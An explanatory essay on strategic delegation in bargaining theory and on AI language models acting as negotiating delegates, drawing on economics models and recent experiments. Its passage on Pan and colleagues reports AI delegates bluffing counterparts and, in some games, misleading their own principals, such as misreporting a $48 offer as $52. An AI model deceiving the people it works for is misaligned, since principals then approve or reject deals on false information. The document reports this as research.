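For example, suppose two countries each value the project at 1, and σ = 2. If the delegates share their principals' views, the project goes ahead whenever the cost is below 1, which happens 75 per cent of the time. With side payments, each principal sends a delegate who values the project at −0.5, and it goes ahead only 37.5 per cent of the time. Each country's expected payoff falls from 1.125 to about 0.84. Neither country pays the other, because the countries are identical and their delegates are equally reluctant. In general,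 delegation with side payments divides the project's chance of approval by the number of countries.

Side payments are still worthwhile if the countries differ enough. If one country values the project at 3 and the other at −1, the average is still 1. Without side payments, the second country approves the project only when the cost is below −1, which happens 25 per cent of the time. With side payments, the project is approved 37.5 per cent of the time, even though the countries appoint reluctant delegates. Harstad concludes that side payments do harm when countries have similar interests, the project is typically valuable and its cost is uncertain.

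### Majority rule

All these models require unanimous agreement. Harstad (2010), in *Strategic delegation and voting rules*, found that majority voting can reverse the choice of delegate. A reluctant delegate still gets better terms in bargaining, but an enthusiastic one is more likely to be in the winning coalition.

A working version of the paper, Harstad's (2008) *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, sets out the mechanism. Many districts elect delegates, who vote on a project and on transfers between districts. A randomly chosen delegate forms a coalition just large enough to pass a proposal. The cheapest supporters are those who value the project most, because they will vote for it without compensation and may even pay for it to pass. The coalition taxes the outvoted districts up to a legal limit and shares the proceeds. A district with an enthusiastic delegate pays more if it is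 in the coalition, but it is less likely to be left out and taxed.

The balance depends on the size of the majority required. A small majority can tax many districts for the benefit of a few, so belonging to it is valuable and districts elect enthusiastic delegates. A large majority has few districts to tax and many members to share with, so bargaining power matters more and districts elect reluctant delegates.

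To illustrate Harstad's formula, suppose the project is worth zero on average before its cost, which ranges from −3 to 3, is known. District-level shocks to the delegates' values range from −1 to 1, the tax limit is 1, and the delegate who forms the coalition keeps half of its surplus. Under simple majority, districts elect delegates who value the project 0.5 more than they do. The project passes 67 per cent of the time, although it is worth having only 50 per cent of the time. If two thirds must agree, districts elect delegates who value the project 1 less than they do, and it passes 39 per cent of the time. As the requirement approaches unanimity, this gap approaches 3 and the project almost never passes. The best majority requirement in this example is about 59 per cent.

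Harstad notes that the prediction fits a common view of the European Union, in which the Council, which usually needs unanimity or a large majority, is more attached to the status quo than the Commission or the Parliament, which decide by simple majority. The evidence is only suggestive, because members of the Council are also ministers at home. Voters who chose a minister for being reluctant in Brussels would get the same reluctance in domestic policy, which Harstad treats as a drawback that limits strategic delegation.

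## What makes a tough delegate effective, and how far AI negotiators meet the conditions

The models above assume that a principal can obtain a delegate with the right preferences, that the other side knows those preferences, and that the delegate then bargains without interference. Any of these assumptions can fail with a human delegate, and they raise further difficulties when the delegate is a large language model, which learns what its principal wants from a written prompt.

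### Setting the delegate's incentives

Segendorff's principals pay a fixed wage and choose among citizens whose tastes they cannot change. A principal has more control if a contract can tie the delegate's pay to the deal. In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed that principals who make such contracts public can sustain any cooperative outcome, meaning one to which no alternative is better for both principals.

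Suppose two delegates divide one unit, and each earns a fee only if their principal gets at least a target share. If the targets add up to 1, only one division earns both delegates their fee. A principal who raised their target would make the talks fail, because no division would then earn both delegates their fee. The same reasoning applies whether the targets split the unit evenly or 90 to 10. Contracts could therefore spare both principals the losses they suffer when both use strong delegation, but the theory doesn't determine which division they will reach.

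Kirstein (2024) showed how a principal can make a delegate tough with two payments, a small share of the deal and a high reward if talks fail. Suppose both principals are risk-neutral and would split the unit equally in person. Principal 1 instead sends a risk-neutral delegate who earns 10 per cent of principal 1's share, or 0.05 if there is no deal. The Nash product becomes

(0.1x − 0.05)(1 − x),

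which is largest at x = 0.75. After paying the delegate, principal 1 keeps 0.675 instead of 0.5, and never has to pay the reward for failure. Cutting the delegate's commission to 6 per cent raises x to about 0.92, because the delegate now has less to gain from a deal. But if both principals offer the 6 per cent contract, each delegate needs five sixths of the unit to prefer a deal to failure, and they cannot agree.

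Such a contract also leaves little room for error. In Burtraw's model, imprecise instructions were enough to make some talks fail.

A language model has no salary to adjust, so its principal can choose only the model and the prompt. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what negotiating style, and the answers went into the prompt for that person's delegate. The delegates then bargained for a week without consulting anyone. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

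The company also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus delegates also completed about two more deals each. The price gaps may partly reflect better choices of trading partner, since the experiment randomised which model each person got but not who traded with whom.

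These results show the value of a more skilled delegate, whereas the theory concerns a delegate whose preferences differ from the principal's. The bargaining styles that participants requested come closer to testing the theory. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices. They also had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. The test is weak because participants chose their own styles. A request to "negotiate hard" may also change a delegate's manner without changing the worst deal it will accept.

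The principals also could not easily tell which delegate had served them better. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier competition in which prompts mattered more. The 253 entrants each wrote a prompt for the same model, and the resulting delegates played about 120,000 negotiations against one another. Delegates with warmer prompts reached agreement more often. In negotiations over several issues, where trading concessions can benefit both sides, this earned them more points overall. When delegates reached a deal, however, warm ones claimed less of the value and dominant ones claimed more. A tough prompt could therefore win better terms but also make talks more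 likely to fail, the same trade-off that Schelling's house buyer faced.

This is evidence that principals can shape a delegate through its prompt, although entrants chose how warm to make their prompts, so warm prompts may have differed in other ways. The delegates also all ran on an old, small model, GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since surpassed several times.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested the condition more directly by varying one number in the prompt, each delegate's patience. Delegates for a buyer and a seller negotiated the quantity and total price of a supply contract over at most ten rounds. At a patience of 0.9, a profit agreed one round later was worth 90 per cent as much, and at 0.4 only 40 per cent. Theory predicts that in alternating-offers bargaining the more patient side gets more, because it loses less by refusing an offer.

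The models responded to patience settings in the direction theory predicts. In pairings of leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, buyers took 81 per cent of the gains when they had the higher patience setting and 46 per cent when the seller did. Theory predicted 91 and 13 per cent, so the actual splits were more even. In the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, patience settings accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the design produced in how the gains were divided.

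The choice of model also mattered, but capability alone did not explain the results. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was highly capable, yet it kept only 27 per cent of the gains when selling to the other companies' models. Every delegate in Project Deal came from one company, so the advantage stronger models had there may not carry over to a market with models from several companies.

The same experiments suggest that imprecise instructions affect AI delegates differently than in Burtraw's model. Talks ended in agreement in 98.9 per cent of cases. But the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A principal who wants a tough delegate therefore has less reason to worry that a weak model will reach deadlock than that it will agree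 to a loss.

### Letting the other side see the incentives

Kirstein's contract works because the other side knows about the reward for failure and bargains accordingly. If the contract is secret, principal 2 makes the same offers whether or not it exists, so principal 1 gains nothing from a delegate who refuses good ones. Principal 1 would do better to tell the delegate privately to accept any offer worth having. Principal 2 can work this out and therefore has no reason to believe that a tough contract exists. Michael Katz made this argument in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) and concluded that unobservable contracts have no value as commitments. A published contract has the same weakness if the principal can secretly replace it.

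Fershtman and Kalai replied in *Unobserved Delegation* (1997), using the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of a sum of money and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. They identified conditions under which delegation can change the outcome even if the other side cannot observe the delegation.

Laboratory behaviour in this game differs from the simplest theory, in which a responder accepts any positive amount. According to *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), about half of proposers offer an even split, and responders often reject offers below 20 per cent. A responder might therefore hope to gain by sending a delegate known to reject low offers, while a proposer, who only makes an offer, has no obvious need for a commitment.

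Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested delegation on both sides of the game. Principals could set a delegate's pay for each possible offer. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether they had chosen to delegate or the experiment required it. Since the proposer's delegate was not a commitment device, something other than Schelling's mechanism must have helped. When responders sent delegates whose incentives the proposer could not see, they got less than without delegation, because proposers expected those delegates to accept tough offers.

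If the other side cannot check, a principal may also lie about having delegated. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an ultimatum game in which proposers could hand the decision to a third party or make it themselves and blame the third party. Responders could not tell who had decided. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it.

With an AI delegate, the other side normally sees messages and offers but not the prompt. The delegate can say that its prompt forbids it to pay more than $16,000, but that is only another message from an interested party. Showing the prompt isn't proof either, because the principal may have added other instructions or may change the prompt before the next offer. The prompt would work as a commitment only if someone the other side trusts confirmed which instructions the delegate is running on and prevented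 changes during the talks. A platform that hosts both delegates could do this if both principals trusted it.

Experiments on AI negotiators have mostly not tested this condition. Liang and Xu told each delegate both patience settings, so each side could see the other's incentives. In Project Deal the prompts were private, and aggressive instructions had little effect. Katz's argument would predict this result for instructions meant to work as commitments, but the instructions may have failed for other reasons, and no version of the market made the prompts public for comparison.

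There is more direct evidence that AI delegates make claims the other side should not believe. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recorded delegates that threatened to turn to other buyers in a game with no other buyers. They also looked for delegates that presented a principal's mild preference as a fixed limit, which is Schelling's tactic without the commitment. If such bluffs are common, a delegate with a real limit will find it harder to convince the other side.

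A counterpart might learn something from the model's identity, which is easier to establish than its prompt. In Liang and Xu's pairings of models from different companies, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro tended to open by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the gains. A principal could choose a model for its known bargaining style, much as a client hires a lawyer with a reputation. But the patience setting moved the division by about 35 percentage points, while swapping the two companies' models between buyer and seller moved it by 7 to 18. The hidden prompt would therefore still matter more than the choice of model.

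### Keeping to the brief

A commitment also fails if the principal can step in and accept what the delegate has refused. Schelling's board of directors cannot do this because it is out of reach, and under Segendorff's strong delegation the principal cannot do it after talks break down.

Contact with the principal can nevertheless help a delegate. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* describes an experiment by Schotter and colleagues in which people bargained either face to face or through a human delegate. Talks failed in 6 per cent of face-to-face cases and in roughly 15 per cent of cases where the principal could instruct the delegate only once. The failures came mainly from the price limits that principals set. When the principal and delegate could consult four times, the side with the delegate got an even larger share.

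Pan and colleagues found a similar benefit for AI delegates in 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In the basic version, the delegate received its principal's preferences in the prompt and bargained alone. In the other version, it had to learn those preferences by asking the principal, simulated by another language model. It could consult the principal privately throughout the talks and needed the principal's consent to any deal. The other side's delegate still bargained alone and could not see these conversations.

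An involved principal raised the delegate's payout by 13.7 per cent on average. The gain was 36 per cent in a game about the price of one good, but close to zero in two games where the players divided several kinds of item. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

Two further versions help to explain the gain. A principal who gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you" did not improve payouts, which were 0.3 per cent lower than when the delegate bargained alone. A principal who took part in an opening discussion and then stayed passive raised payouts by 7.0 per cent, so about half the gain came from that first discussion.

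This does not contradict Schelling. Pan and colleagues compared delegates with and without a principal to consult, but the other side could not see that a delegate had a principal who could give in, and had no way to pressure that principal. They therefore did not test whether a delegate can hold a commitment when the other side knows that the principal could release the delegate from it. A better test would tell the other side that it could appeal to the principal.

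The study also gives reason to doubt that AI delegates keep to their brief. Misconduct towards the other side, such as false urgency or inaccurate claims about earlier offers, roughly doubled when a principal was present. In 14.3 per cent of games, delegates misled or wrongly pressured their own principals. One delegate reported an offer of $52 when it was $48. This behaviour persisted with passive principals and did not correlate with payouts, so it doesn't explain the better deals. It matters for control because a principal who sees the talks only through the delegate's reports may approve or reject a deal on false information.

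### When honest instructions are a mistake

A delegate that follows a fixed rule exactly may still not do what is best for its principal. The principal may then gain by misstating their preferences to their own delegate, rather than to the bargaining rule as in Crawford and Varian's game.

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, treats a delegate as a rule that turns each possible report from the principal into an action, such as a bid. The actions that some report would produce are the reachable ones. By changing the report, the principal can obtain any reachable action and no others. The most that a principal can gain by lying is therefore

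the payoff from the best reachable action − the payoff from the action that follows an honest report.

Honest instructions are optimal only if this difference is zero, which means that they already lead the delegate to the best action any instructions could produce. That action need not be the best one overall. For example, a delegate that always bids the same amount, whatever its instructions, is useless but gives its principal no reason to lie.

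Dube applies this to a delegate whose safety rule limits bids to 40 per cent of the reported value, when the best bid is half the true value. Suppose an item is worth $100 to the principal, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and the rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. A bid of b wins with probability b/100 and has an expected profit of (100 − b) × b/100, which is largest at b = 50. If the principal honestly reports $100, the delegate can bid only $40, for an expected profit of $24. Inflating the report by a factor of 1.25, to $125, cancels the rule by raising the limit to $50. The delegate then bids $50, for an expected profit of $25.

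A fixed limit of $40 would remove the reason to lie, since no report could produce a higher bid, but it would also rule out the best bid. Dube proves that this trade-off is general. If a restriction moves the delegate away from its principal's best reachable action, and some other report would still make that action available, then honesty is not optimal. When Dube imposed a cap of this kind on language models from five providers, honest reports left money unclaimed with every model, and inflated reports recovered it.

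These results concern auctions and general mechanisms, not the Nash solution, and they hold the behaviour of the other side's delegate fixed. However, Liang and Xu found a similar pattern in bargaining when they tested which patience setting served the principal best. When the principal's true patience was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers with a setting of 0.9, but five of the nine did better as buyers with a lower one. As a buyer, GPT-5-mini earned 234 more at 0.7 than at 0.9, in a game where the total gains were about 2,160 with high demand and 960 with low demand. When the principal's true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if the prompt overstated it as 0.9.

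The comparison with Dube is loose because the other side also saw the setting and could react to it. But the buyers' results go against the idea that a principal should always make a delegate as patient, and so as tough, as possible. The best setting depended on the model, the role and the true cost of delay, so a principal would have to find it by trial, and perhaps again after changing models.
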